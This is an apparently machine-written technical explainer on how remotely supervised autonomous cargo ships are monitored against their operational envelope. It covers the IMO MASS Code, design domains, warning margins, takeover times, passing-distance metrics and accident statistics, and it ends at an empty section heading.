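# Performance metrics and continuous monitoring of autonomous systems under human oversight, with the limits of monitoring at sea

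## What a supervisor of an autonomous system has to watch

An autonomous system is a machine that can carry out a task, under stated conditions, without a person deciding each action. Examples include driverless taxis, inspection drones and the cargo ships that regulators call maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS). Authorities typically approve such a machine only for certain places, weather and traffic, and a person remains responsible for stepping in when those conditions no longer hold or are about to end. Whoever monitors the system, or the monitoring software, must therefore detect the change early enough for an intervention to work.

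A person who operates a ship steers it, sets its speed and keeps the lookout, and so learns about changes while doing the job. A supervisor does little of this for most of a voyage, and has to gather from displays and alerts what the operator would have seen through the window. The supervisor also has to keep track of what the automation has detected, what it is about to do, and whether it is still fit to do it. The problem is old. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people supervise semiautonomous vehicles that work under water, out of sight and at a distance.

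### Remote control, constant watch and autonomy on call

An ordinary ship's autopilot shows how operating a system can gradually become supervising it. In *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) call the autopilot autonomous on open water, where the officer knows that nothing lies ahead for some time and can leave it unattended. Among other ships it is merely automatic, because it would hold its course even into a collision and the officer has to keep judging whether to leave it on. If it is connected to a radar that sounds an alert well before any danger, it is autonomous again until the alert sounds. The autopilot steers the same way in every case, but the officer cannot always rely on it without looking. Rødseth and Wennersberg therefore reject numbered levels of autonomy and argue that a function either has autonomy under given conditions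 or lacks it.

This leaves the person on shore with three kinds of work. In remote control, an operator steers the ship in real time. In automation under constant watch, the machine performs the manoeuvre while a person monitors it throughout. *MASS operations in port calls* (Braga and Fjørtoft, 2025) gives automatic docking as an example. In autonomy on call, nobody watches continuously. According to the *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), the operator stays on standby until the system explicitly requests help, then takes over by remote control.

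Rødseth and Wennersberg advise against constant watch, at least when one person watches one ship on which almost nothing happens, because people in that position lose track of the situation. They would rather have the automation alert the operator when needed, leaving the operator free for other work. This arrangement relies on the software to detect hazards. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* sorts encounters with a hazard into five scenarios. In three of them the system detects the hazard, in one only the operator does, and in the last the hazard goes unnoticed. An operator on standby has little chance of catching what the system has missed, so hazards that a watching operator might have caught go unnoticed.

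*Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) gives three reasons, specific to ships, for keeping a person involved. A large ship costs so much, and can do so much damage, that a staffed control centre is worth paying for. Most merchant ships also move slowly and have room to manoeuvre, which gives a distant person some hope of intervening in time. Finally, an algorithm can model wind and shoals, but it cannot predict what the human at the helm of another vessel will do. Operators are even more cautious in practice. Braga and Fjørtoft note that, as of 2025, the best-known autonomous cargo ship, the Norwegian *Yara Birkeland*, still had people on board, as did the two ferries that the grocery distributor ASKO runs on the Oslo fjord.

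### The envelope and the states of a ship

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). The voluntary code applies to cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

The vocabulary in Chapter 4 of the Code is easiest to follow with an example, here an invented coastal cargo ship that travels at 12 knots, about 370 metres a minute, with nobody on board. A camera and a radar find other vessels, and software steers around them. The supervisor sits in a remote operations centre (ROC), where people can operate some or all of the ship's functions from a distance. The supervisor is also the ship's master, since IMO requires one human master to be responsible for the ship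 at any given time and allows that master to work from a ROC when nobody is aboard.

A ship's operational envelope describes what the whole ship can and cannot do, including how work is divided between people and automation. Operation inside the envelope counts as normal. An operational design domain (ODD) is the range of conditions in which a single system or function, such as detecting vessels by camera, works as intended. Whether a system is within its ODD depends on wind, waves, geography and the condition of the equipment, so a worn or broken component can take it outside its ODD even on a calm day.

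Suppose heavy rain blinds a ship's camera, putting camera detection outside its operational design domain (ODD). The radar still tracks the traffic, and the ship's approval allows it to continue on radar alone, so the ship as a whole is still inside its operational envelope. The IMO calls this a degraded state, a deviation from normal operation that could lead to a fallback state.

If everything inside the envelope is normal operation, then the ship with the blinded camera is both operating normally and deviating from normal operation. The Code's chapter on certificates does list degraded states under normal operation. A supervisor whose display showed only whether the ship was inside its envelope would see no change when the camera was blinded, although the ship had lost one of its two means of finding traffic.

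If the radar then fails, the ship can no longer detect other vessels, so it cannot stay within its envelope. It enters a fallback state that its designers defined in advance for this situation, in which it stops and holds its position. IMO asks only that a fallback state should not result in an intolerable risk, and Rødseth and colleagues observe that it may be impossible to define a fully safe condition for a ship at sea with a stopped engine.

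Suppose, finally, that the thrusters fail to hold the ship in place and the wind pushes it back towards the traffic. The ship is now in an unsafe state because it is outside its envelope and has no working fallback. This can lead directly to an accident if nobody corrects it, so the contingency plans have to be put into action. IMO's definition also covers a system that is exceeding its capabilities, so a system can be in an unsafe state even if nothing has broken.

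In this story the rain and the radar failure are unrelated, but they could be linked, because heavy rain also clutters a radar picture. IMO therefore asks designers to plan for foreseeable events that impair several systems at once, as well as for single failures. A supervisor who sees a degraded state has reason to ask what the remaining systems have in common with the one that dropped out.

### From limit to action

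Between the first drops of rain and a safe outcome, six steps have to work.

1. **Limits.** Someone has to have set down, in terms that a machine can check, where the camera and the radar stop being good enough.
2. **Measurement.** Instruments have to supply the current value of whatever the limit refers to, such as visibility.
3. **Detection.** A runtime monitor, which is software that checks during operation whether a system's inputs, outputs or condition are acceptable, has to compare the measurement with the limit. IMO expects every autonomous or remotely operated system to be able to detect whether it is within its ODD.
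4. **Alert.** The result has to reach the supervisor and attract attention, which is harder if earlier alerts were false, that is, if nothing needed the supervisor's attention when they sounded.
5. **Understanding.** The supervisor has to work out what has failed, what is around the ship and what will happen next.
6. **Action.** The supervisor or an automatic fallback has to change what the ship is doing, and the ship has to respond.

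The steps follow one another, so a delay in one leaves less time for the rest. Suppose that the radar fails while the ship is heading at 12 knots for an anchored barge 2,220 metres away, and leave the automatic fallback aside for now. The ship would reach the barge in six minutes. It needs the last two to turn clear, which leaves 240 seconds for everything else. Measurement and detection take 90 seconds. This is the detection delay, the time between the start of the trouble and the moment the monitor reports it. If the alert follows at once, 150 seconds remain until the last moment at which intervention can still prevent harm. This is the time budget. The supervisor needs 120 seconds from the alert to understand the situation and get effective control, which is the takeover time. The turn therefore begins with 30 seconds, or about 185 metres, to spare.

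If detection took a minute longer, the supervisor would respond just as quickly but have only 90 seconds to do so, and the turn would begin 30 seconds too late. An investigator who looked only at the supervisor's response would find nothing wrong with it, or might even blame it for being slow. If the barge were instead a ship coming the other way at the same speed, the gap would close in three minutes rather than six, and even the faster detection would be too slow.

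Rødseth and colleagues turn this into a condition for leaving the controls:

*T*<sub>DL</sub> > *T*<sub>MR</sub>

*T*<sub>MR</sub> is the longest time an operator will need to reach the controls, grasp the situation and be ready to act, and *T*<sub>DL</sub> is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe without help. Each function on board has its own *T*<sub>DL</sub>, and the lowest value governs the whole ship. If navigation could manage alone for ten minutes but the power supply for only three, the supervisor would have three minutes to get ready to act. In the proposed control sequence, the automation requests intervention when traffic becomes too dense, keeps steering while it waits for the operator, and goes into fallback if *T*<sub>DL</sub> runs out before the operator is ready.

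An alert at the edge of the ODD therefore comes too late for a supervisor on call, because no safe time remains for a handover. Rødseth and Wennersberg confine unattended operation to a smaller region inside the ODD, from which there is still time to hand over, and they call this constrained autonomy. IMO's list of alerts allows for a similar margin by including one for a critical system that "exceeds or is about to exceed" its ODD. Detecting that a system is about to exceed its ODD is much harder than detecting that it already has, because the monitor has to predict.

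It is not settled how long a supervisor needs to take control. Rødseth and Wennersberg think it very likely that an operator in a control centre can do so in less than a minute, an opinion based partly on experiments with car drivers. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a paper on detecting hazards at sea with vision-language models, cites survey results from Wróbel and colleagues that suggest it takes minutes, though these concern conventional merchant ships and include the walk to the controls. Neither figure comes from timing remote operators at work. The coastal ship would travel less than 370 metres before anyone had control on the first estimate, and perhaps a kilometre on the second. It would be unwise to design for the shorter time until someone has measured it in a working ROC, especially where one person supervises several ships. *Foundation models on the bridge* also cites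 a controlled study in which operators did worse with three vessels than with one.

### Sudden departures and slow drift

The radar failure is a departure, the crossing of an envelope or ODD limit. It happens at a definite moment, and a monitor can detect it by comparing the latest measurement with the limit. The monitor has to be fast. In the barge example, each extra ten seconds uses up about 60 metres, so the monitor cannot collect a week of data before deciding.

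Drift is a gradual change in the system, its inputs or its performance, and it may continue for a long time without crossing a limit. Suppose that salt slowly builds up on the camera's window. The camera's average detection range for a small boat was 2,000 metres when the ship entered service, and it falls by 20 metres each week. After half a year it is down to about 1,480 metres. If the approved minimum is 1,200 metres, no alert has sounded. Yet the ship now detects a small boat almost a minute and a half later than it used to, which leaves that much less time to respond.

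A monitor built to detect departures will miss this drift. On any one day the detection range may vary by hundreds of metres with light, sea state and the size of the boat, which hides a loss of 20 metres a week. A limit tight enough to detect the effect of the salt would set off the monitor on every hazy afternoon, and the supervisor would soon have reason to distrust it. To find drift, a monitor has to pool many observations made in similar conditions and compare them with an earlier period. That averaging would delay its report of the radar failure by days, so a ship needs both kinds of monitor. A radar failure requires someone at the controls within minutes, while a dirty window can be cleaned at the next port.

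The instruments that the fast monitor relies on can also drift. If the ship's wind limit is 30 knots and its wind sensor has come to read 10 per cent low, a true wind of 33 knots registers as 29.7. The ship has left its envelope, but the monitor, although working as designed, raises no alarm. The error can be detected only by comparing the sensor's readings with those of a second instrument, a shore station or the same sensor when it was new.

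## Turning an operational envelope into measurable limits

Permission to sail "along the coast in moderate weather" describes an operation, but no monitor can check it. Someone has to replace "moderate weather" with quantities that instruments on board can measure, and set a limit for each at which the permission ends. They also have to set an earlier threshold at which the supervisor gets a warning.

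### What the MASS Code asks for

Under section 8.3 of IMO's Code, an operational envelope should define the ship's functions, states and use cases, and the area of operation, including the radio coverage and traffic there. It should also give the environmental limits, the limits that apply in each mode of operation during a voyage, the division of tasks between people and systems, and any other factor that significantly affects operations.

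The ODD of a single system should be based on a risk assessment. Its design documents should state the conditions in which the system operates safely, reasonably foreseeable malfunctions, the extent of human interaction, and what must be in place before anyone switches the system on. They should also describe external and internal conditions, for which IMO gives the examples of geographical boundaries, maximum wind speed and wave height.

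IMO also expects each system to be able to detect whether it is within its ODD, so a limit is of little use unless something on board can measure it. "A ten-minute average wind below 30 knots" is a usable limit, whereas "calm conditions" is too vague to measure. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a German railway specification under which engineers first define an ODD and can then work out which sensors they need to detect its limits.

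IMO sets almost no numerical limits. Its annex suggests a traffic limit of "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles", and the adopted text still has the X in place of a number. A code for cargo ships of every size could hardly set a single wind limit, but without prescribed numbers, a limit is only as good as the designer's risk assessment and the flag state administration's scrutiny of it.

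### From a voyage to a set of situations

Rødseth and colleagues developed a method for turning a voyage into a list of variables. They start with a ship that sails between the Norwegian ports of Orkanger and Trondheim, and divide the trip in each direction into ten legs and port operations. Many of these twenty parts are similar, so they merge them into six use cases that are not tied to a place, such as transit in sheltered water. Each use case consists of ranges for variables such as traffic density, speed and the depth of water under the keel, and constraints such as a maximum wave height of two metres or operation in daylight only.

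The designer then assigns each function, such as energy production, cargo handling or navigation, either to the automation or to an operator whom the automation assists, for every situation in which the function is active. In the Norwegian example, eight such assignments cover the three functions for the whole voyage. Navigation in sheltered water needs two of them, because the automation steers in normal traffic and an operator takes charge in dense traffic. Crossing the traffic threshold therefore changes who is responsible, but the ship can keep sailing.

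Rødseth and colleagues require the assignments to have no gaps and no overlaps. If *O* is the set of all states inside the envelope, and *M*<sub>jk</sub> is the *k*th group of states assigned for function *j*, then for each function every state in *O* must belong to exactly one *M*<sub>jk</sub>. It is easy to make a mistake here. For example, if the automation navigates when fewer than eight ships are nearby and the operator navigates when more than eight are nearby, nobody is responsible when there are exactly eight.

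The method was meant to make a ship easier to move. Of the six sets of guidelines for autonomous ships that Rødseth and colleagues reviewed, five required the applicant to state the geographical area, so a move could force a costly new approval. Under their proposal, the owner would only have to show that each use case on the new route fits inside a use case that the authority has already approved:

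*U*<sub>new</sub> ⊆ *U*<sub>approved</sub>

A ship approved for two-metre waves and a certain traffic density could then move to any fjord with smaller waves and no more traffic, if the other variables also stayed in range. However, IMO's Code includes the geographic area in the envelope. If a change in the initial assumptions alters the approved description of operations, the owner should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment.

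Fjørtoft and Rødseth, in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (2020), pair states with events, such as "open water in good visibility" with "another ship crosses ahead", and place each pair in one of three regions. In the first, the automation handles the situation alone. In the second, an operator must act or supervise. In the third, nobody can say in advance whether the automation will find a solution. The fallback states lie outside all three regions.

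The uncertain region makes the supervisor's deadline impossible to calculate. To find the deadline, a designer traces every route from the present state to a fallback, adds up the shortest time the ship can spend in each state along each route, and takes the smallest total. If one route takes three minutes plus two and another takes four, the deadline is four minutes. A route through the uncertain region has no such total, so Fjørtoft and Rødseth either put a time limit on the automation's attempt, after which it must alert the operator, or give the situation to the operator from the start.

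They illustrate the result with a ship that follows a planned track and moves between three states. Its state depends on visibility, the predicted closest distance to another ship, and the time until that approach. When the predicted distance falls below one nautical mile, the ship leaves the first state and starts collision avoidance. If the conflict gets worse, the ship enters the third state, where the operator's deadline is likely to be shorter. If the ship leaves the envelope, it makes a full stop.

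### A table of limits

The table applies this approach to one leg of the route of the coastal cargo ship from the earlier example. All the numbers are invented. The fourth column shows the fastest change the designer has planned for, multiplied by the time needed to respond. The gap between the warning and the limit has to be larger than this product.

| Quantity | Limit | Warning at | Fastest change × response time | Measured by |
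|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, ten-minute average | 30 knots at most | 22 knots | 0.2 knots/min × 30 min = 6 knots | Anemometer |
| Wave height | 2.0 m at most | 1.5 m | 0.01 m/min × 35 min = 0.35 m | Wave radar |
| Visibility | 2,000 m at least | 3,000 m | 200 m/min × 4 min = 800 m | Visibility meter |
| Traffic density | 8 ships within six nautical miles | 5 ships | 1 ship per 3 min × 6 min = 2 ships | Radar and ships' position broadcasts |
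| Distance off track | 150 m at most | 60 m | 32 m/min × 2.5 min = 80 m | Satellite positioning |
| Predicted passing distance, next 20 minutes | 0.5 nautical miles at least | 1.0 nautical mile | 0.08 nautical miles/min × 5 min = 0.4 nautical miles | Radar |
| Sensor health | Camera or radar working | Either one lost | Sudden | Self-tests and cross-checks |
| Link quality, round-trip delay | 1.0 second at most | 0.6 seconds | 0.05 seconds/min × 6 min = 0.3 seconds | Timed test messages |

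The response times differ because some responses take longer to carry out. A ship that has strayed off its track needs a supervisor to correct its course with the rudder, but a ship in rising wind may have to sail to shelter.

The rows also differ in what happens when a limit is crossed. The 30-knot wind limit applies to the whole ship, so crossing it calls for a fallback state. The visibility limit applies only to the camera's ODD, so crossing it leads to a degraded state. The Code's certificate form allows for this distinction, because IMO wants designers to state clearly where a limit differs between modes of operation or between normal and degraded states. For example, the traffic limit might fall from eight ships to three when the camera is unavailable.

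Fjørtoft and Rødseth suggest measuring visibility with a camera. The example ship uses a separate meter, because if the camera also measured whether conditions were suitable for its own use, a fault in it could give the monitor a false reading.

### Why the margin depends on time

Suppose that a quantity rises towards its limit by at most *r* each minute, and that the whole response takes *R* minutes from the moment the quantity passes the warning value. By the time the response is complete, the quantity may have risen by *r* × *R*. The instrument may also read too low by some amount *e*, in which case the true value was already higher than it seemed when the warning came. The margin *m* between warning and limit therefore has to satisfy

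*m* > *r* × *R* + *e*

The margin in the wind row can be checked against an approaching front that raises the wind by 0.2 knots a minute. A ten-minute average lags five minutes behind a steady rise, the supervisor needs two minutes to take control, and the nearest sheltered water is 23 minutes away, so *R* is 30 minutes. The wind can rise by 6 knots in that time. If the anemometer may also read 1 knot low, the margin has to be more than 7 knots, so the 8 knots in the table is enough.

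At 14:00 the average reaches 22 knots and the alert sounds. The true wind is already 24 knots, because the average lags by 1 knot and the instrument reads another knot low. By 14:02 the supervisor has control and turns the ship towards shelter. The ship arrives at 14:25 in 29 knots of wind, five minutes before the wind reaches the limit.

Now suppose the designer had set the warning at 27 knots, 3 knots below the limit. The alert would sound at 14:25, when the ship should have been reaching shelter. The true wind would already be 29 knots and would pass the limit five minutes later. The ship would spend the last 20 minutes of the trip outside its envelope and arrive in 34 knots of wind.

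A wide margin, however, causes more unnecessary warnings. To allow for a wind that rises twice as fast, the designer would need a margin of more than 13 knots, and the warning would sound below 17 knots, on many ordinary breezy days. On a leg where shelter is 48 minutes away, even the original rate of rise requires a margin of more than 12 knots. A single warning value for the whole voyage would therefore trigger too late on some legs and too often on others, which is a good reason to set a separate margin for each situation.

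The monitor could instead estimate how fast the wind is rising and warn when it is projected to pass 30 knots before the ship could reach shelter. A 24-knot wind would then cause an alert only if it was rising. But gusts make the rate hard to estimate over a few minutes.

A designer who puts an average response time into the formula will leave too little time for slower responses. There may be little time to spare. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites a survey in which the time available in hazardous situations was also only several minutes and varied widely.

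Some changes happen too fast for any warning margin to help. A squall can add 15 knots of wind within a couple of minutes, and a radar can fail instantly. The table therefore sets the sensor-health warning at the loss of one of two sensors, while the other still works. For squalls, the ship needs either a fallback that still works in the stronger wind or a rule that keeps it in port when squalls are forecast.

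### Stability as a monitored limit

The Code's fullest account of a monitored limit concerns stability, a ship's ability to return upright after wind or waves heel it over. In Chapter 19, IMO asks for a stability control system that continuously measures how far and how sharply the ship moves, assesses its stability, and identifies when that stability is outside the operational envelope. If the motions exceed predefined thresholds, the system should raise an alert and suggest a change of speed or course to suit the direction of the waves.

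IMO also expects it to detect both existing and predictable stability failures, and to suggest action if the approved voyage plan may take the ship beyond its thresholds. If the plan leads into steep following seas at midnight, an alert at six in the evening gives the supervisor six hours to choose another route, far more time than any margin on the ship's present rolling could provide.

An independent function or a person should be able to supervise the stability system continuously and detect when it has failed or is performing less well. This matters because no instrument reads stability directly. Software has to calculate it from data such as weights, tank levels and draught, and a wrong cargo weight can make a ship that is close to its limit appear to have ample stability.

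Stability is well suited to measurable limits because the 2008 Intact Stability Code already set numerical criteria for ships, which autonomous ships must also meet. Designers have no comparable existing figure for how many vessels collision-avoidance software can handle at once.

### Limits that interact and conditions nobody listed

A table of separate limits works only if every combination of permitted values is safe. Suppose the wind is 28 knots, the waves are 1.8 metres high and visibility is 2,100 metres. Every value is within its limit, yet the ship is rolling, spray is reaching the camera, and wave echoes are cluttering the radar when the supervisor most needs it. The table therefore probably permits some unsafe combinations, in which several values are close to their limits at once.

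A designer can cut off a corner with a combined rule, such as dividing the wind by 30 and the wave height by 2 and requiring the results to total no more than 1.6. In the example they come to 0.93 and 0.90, so the ship would be outside its envelope. But eight quantities form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, and nobody is likely to have evidence about all of them. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, observe that the range of a single variable can be quite evident, but the connections between variables are almost impossible to define beforehand when they depend on something as complex as weather.

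Missing variables are harder to handle, because every reading can be normal while the danger lies in something the table leaves out. A sailing regatta may put a hundred small boats in the ship's path, yet the traffic count could stay at four because few of them broadcast their position and many are poor radar targets. According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), it is impossible to enumerate every conceivable driving situation, and tests should at least cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. That is a sensible minimum, but such tests cannot reveal a scenario the designers never thought of.

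Structured checklists reduce omissions. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes the international standard ISO 34503, which sorts the conditions for automated road vehicles into scenery, environmental conditions and moving elements such as traffic. It also cites Nakashima and colleagues, who built a similar classification for autonomous ships using System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards in how the parts of a system control one another. Rødseth and colleagues also expect a standardised approach to help, but they acknowledge that research was still needed on how to ensure a complete envelope. Fallback states are meant to cover unforeseen failures too, but they help only if something triggers them, so the ship also needs ways to detect unfamiliar inputs.

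### Limits implied by training data

Software that learned to recognise boats from example images adds a further difficulty, because nobody wrote down the conditions in which it works. These depend on its training images and may have little to do with the quantities in the table. If few of those images showed boats against a low winter sun, the software may miss such a boat on a clear day with 20 kilometres of visibility.

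*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft that use cameras to land, explains that the boundaries of a system's ODD do not always match the boundaries in the data that matter to its learned parts. Some engineers therefore set limits on the input itself. In the railway example in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, experts specified the acceptable image brightness, a rotation of no more than 30 degrees either way and a displacement of at most 5 millimetres. Such limits suit a camera that photographs a part in a controlled position, but they work poorly for a camera on a rolling ship, where light, background and distance all change at once.

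Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, derive the ODD from records of operation instead. Each recorded state becomes a point in a space with one axis for each variable, and software removes near-duplicates so that a thousand hours in the same calm fjord do not count a thousand times. Around each remaining point *i* it places a bell-shaped function *α*<sub>i</sub>, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. A new state *x* then receives a combined score, its affinity:

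*α*(*x*) = 1 − ∏<sub>i</sub> (1 − *α*<sub>i</sub>(*x*))

If two recorded states lie near *x* and contribute 0.6 and 0.5, the affinity of *x* is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The state *x* counts as inside the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. The software sets the threshold using recorded states that it has held back, and the designer decides what share of them it may wrongly exclude. If the designer also has examples of states that must stay outside, the software narrows the bells around nearby points until the affinity of those states is low enough.

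This deals with some interactions without anyone writing a rule. For example, if no record combines strong wind with poor visibility, that corner of the box stays empty. In tests on artificial regions with known boundaries, the method followed curved shapes much better than a convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the points. On a banana-shaped region, the overlap between the true and estimated areas, divided by the total area they cover together, was 0.775 for the new method and 0.338 for the hull.

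Christensen and colleagues also tried the method on two versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one that moves the aircraft vertically and one that moves it horizontally. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one, then tested a million new states for each against the known ODD. More than 99 per cent of the states that the method accepted were inside the ODD, compared with 79 and 74 per cent if it had accepted every state. But with the threshold set to exclude 10 per cent of held-back records, the method recognised only 59 per cent of the valid test states for the vertical system and 46 per cent for the horizontal one, because the records did not cover large parts of the permitted region.

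This would give a supervisor false alerts whenever the ship met safe but unusual conditions. Even in familiar conditions, a 10 per cent allowance could put the ship outside its ODD for about six minutes of every hour. A smaller allowance would reduce the alerts but enlarge the accepted region, which would then include more states with no records close to them.

The method is less dependable when there are many variables and few records. In an artificial test with five variables and sparse data, the overlap at a fixed threshold was at most 0.029 with the default rule for the width of the bell curves, but reached 0.591 with a narrower setting. This matters here because the example ship has eight variables and a new ship has few records.

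Christensen and colleagues say that the result shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If a ship has passed too close to a reef fifty times without touching it, the dangerous route will be inside the derived ODD. Their test data also came from the same processes as the records, so an owner cannot use the results to predict what will happen when a ship that gathered its data in summer sails in winter for the first time.

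They also propose using a falling affinity to warn operators before the ship reaches the boundary. The warning would still need to include the time remaining, since a supervisor cannot tell from an affinity of 0.95 whether two minutes remain or forty.

The method is meant to supplement expert judgement, and for a ship, comparing the recorded conditions with the experts' table could be the most useful result. If the table permits conditions that don't appear in the records, such as 28 knots of wind with visibility of 2,100 metres, the limit rests on judgement alone, and sea trials in those conditions would be especially valuable. If the records include conditions that the table doesn't permit, the ship has already sailed outside its limits, and the owner needs to find out whether anyone received an alert.

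## Which measures show how well the system is performing

A ship can stay within all its limits and still perform badly. It may pass other vessels at 0.55 nautical miles when it had room to pass at two nautical miles, or need its supervisor's help every hour. To judge performance, the owner has to collect results over many hours and compare them with a standard. IMO sets the standard at the level of safety expected of a conventional ship and leaves the owner to agree the evaluation criteria with the flag state. It also expects the ship's systems to log data for analysing performance and to give operators timely indicators of task status.

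Collisions and groundings are lagging measures, which count harm after it has happened. Leading measures can change before anyone is hurt. They include near misses, the margin left to a limit, the time a ship spends degraded or in fallback, and how often people intervene. These measures are only useful if they track the risk of an accident, and several of them can improve while that risk grows.

### Measuring position and passing distance

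Cross-track error is the ship's distance to one side of its planned track. Suppose a leg of length *L* runs from waypoint A to waypoint B and the ship is at P, with *x* measured in metres east and *y* in metres north. Then

*e* = [(*x*<sub>B</sub> − *x*<sub>A</sub>)(*y*<sub>P</sub> − *y*<sub>A</sub>) − (*y*<sub>B</sub> − *y*<sub>A</sub>)(*x*<sub>P</sub> − *x*<sub>A</sub>)] ÷ *L*

A positive result means the ship is left of the track. If B lies 3,000 metres east and 4,000 metres north of A, the leg is 5,000 metres long. A ship 1,600 metres east and 2,000 metres north of A has an error of (3,000 × 2,000 − 4,000 × 1,600) ÷ 5,000 = −80 metres. It is 80 metres right of its track, past the 60-metre warning in the coastal ship's table but inside the 150-metre limit.

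The plain average of this error is a poor measure, because a ship that swings 50 metres to each side in turn averages zero. The root mean square, which squares the errors before averaging them, avoids this. The owner should also leave out deliberate departures from the track, since moving aside for a fishing boat, for example, is correct.

For traffic, the two standard measures are the distance at the closest point of approach (DCPA) and the time to that point (TCPA). Let **p** be the other vessel's position relative to the ship, and **v** its velocity relative to the ship. *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach* (2026) gives the formulas as

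TCPA = −(**p** · **v**) ÷ |**v**|²

DCPA = √( |**p**|² − (**p** · **v**)² ÷ |**v**|² )

Suppose the coastal ship is heading north at 12 knots. A tanker three nautical miles to the east and three to the north is heading west at 9 knots. The relative position **p** is (3, 3), and subtracting the ship's velocity (0, 12) from the tanker's (−9, 0) gives **v** = (−9, −12), a relative speed of 15 knots. The product **p** · **v** is 3 × (−9) + 3 × (−12) = −63, so

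TCPA = 63 ÷ 225 = 0.28 hours, or 16.8 minutes

DCPA = √(18 − 63² ÷ 225) = √0.36 = 0.6 nautical miles

The predicted distance is between the ship's half-mile limit and its one-mile warning value. The closest approach also falls within the next 20 minutes, which the table covers, so the supervisor gets a warning.

The DCPA alone does not show which ship passes ahead. In this encounter the coastal ship would cross ahead of the tanker. If the tanker had started five miles to the north instead of three, the DCPA would still be 0.6 miles, but the tanker would cross ahead. This matters because the international collision regulations (COLREG) require a ship to keep clear of a vessel crossing from its right, and normally to avoid crossing ahead of it. A signed DCPA, (*v*<sub>x</sub>*p*<sub>y</sub> − *v*<sub>y</sub>*p*<sub>x</sub>) ÷ |**v**|, distinguishes the two cases, giving +0.6 for the original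 encounter and −0.6 for the other.

Both measures assume that the vessels keep their course and speed, and small errors matter. If the tanker is really making 10 knots, the DCPA is 0.38 miles, not the 0.6 miles displayed, and the ship is on course to breach its limit. Predictions far ahead are even less reliable. In an example from *Multi-vessel Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Collision Risk Assessment* (2025), two ships counted as a collision risk because their DCPA was 226 metres, although their closest approach was 101.6 minutes away. The coastal ship would travel 20 nautical miles in that time. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) uses both measures, treating DCPA as the severity of an encounter and TCPA as its urgency. Each has a lower limit at which the risk score is highest and an upper limit at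 which it is zero.

An alternative is to draw a ship domain, a zone around the ship that other vessels should not enter. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) points out that a domain shows only whether another vessel enters it, whereas the distance at the closest point of approach (DCPA) shows how close the vessel will come. *2-Level Reinforcement Learning for Ships on Inland Waterways* (2023) combines the two by subtracting from the DCPA the distance the domain extends toward the other vessel. Its software ignores any vessel more than half a nautical mile away. That range is reasonable on a river, but it is no more than the coastal ship's minimum passing distance. An owner should therefore compare passing distances only between similar waters.

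The owner can track performance by storing three values for every encounter: the DCPA before any avoiding action, the TCPA when the ship began to turn, and the smallest actual distance between the vessels. If the coastal ship turned behind the tanker with 11 minutes left and passed it at 1.2 miles, the record would hold 0.6 miles, 11 minutes and 1.2 miles. After a few hundred encounters, the owner can see whether the ship is turning later or passing closer than it used to.

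A count of near misses, such as all passes within a quarter of a mile, is easier to report but discards most of this information. It includes a pass at 0.24 miles but not one at 0.26. If the record is built from the ship's own detections, both measures omit any small boat the ship never detected, even one it passed ten metres away. Finding such cases requires a second source, such as a shore radar or a person who reviews the camera recordings.

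### Why accidents come too slowly

If none of the *n* patients given a treatment suffers a particular adverse event, one can be 95 per cent confident that the event's probability is at most about 3/*n*. The statistician Hanley published this rule in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains it and recommends it to surgeons.

The same rule works for hours at sea. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate *r* per hour, the probability of having none in *n* hours is e<sup>−*rn*</sup>. This falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3, so *r* = 3/*n* is the highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean record. Showing that a ship has fewer than one accident per 10,000 hours therefore takes 30,000 accident-free hours, or about 3.4 years of continuous sailing. If one accident happens, the condition becomes e<sup>−*rn*</sup>(1 + *rn*) = 0.05, which gives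 *rn* = 4.74 and raises the requirement to about 47,400 hours, or 5.4 ship-years.

Even then, one accident per 10,000 hours means one about every 14 months for a ship that never stops, and few owners would be satisfied with that. A target ten times stricter needs 34 ship-years without an accident. Most ships with a true rate of one accident per 20,000 hours, half the target rate, would also fail the test, because each has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 hours without an accident.

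Ten identical ships could collect 30,000 hours in about four months, but their hours can be combined only if the ships run the same software in similar waters. After an update to the collision-avoidance software, it is unclear how far the earlier hours still apply.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to relying on the rule alone. They warn that a deliberately conservative upper bound can lead to poor decisions, and they prefer to combine the new record with existing knowledge. Suppose a sister ship has sailed 20,000 hours without an accident. If those hours count in full, the coastal ship needs 10,000 accident-free hours of its own to reach the same bound. If the software has changed and the owner counts the sister ship's hours at half their value, the coastal ship needs 20,000. The discount is a matter of judgement, but the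 owner has to state it, so the flag state can dispute it.

### What a large road fleet can show

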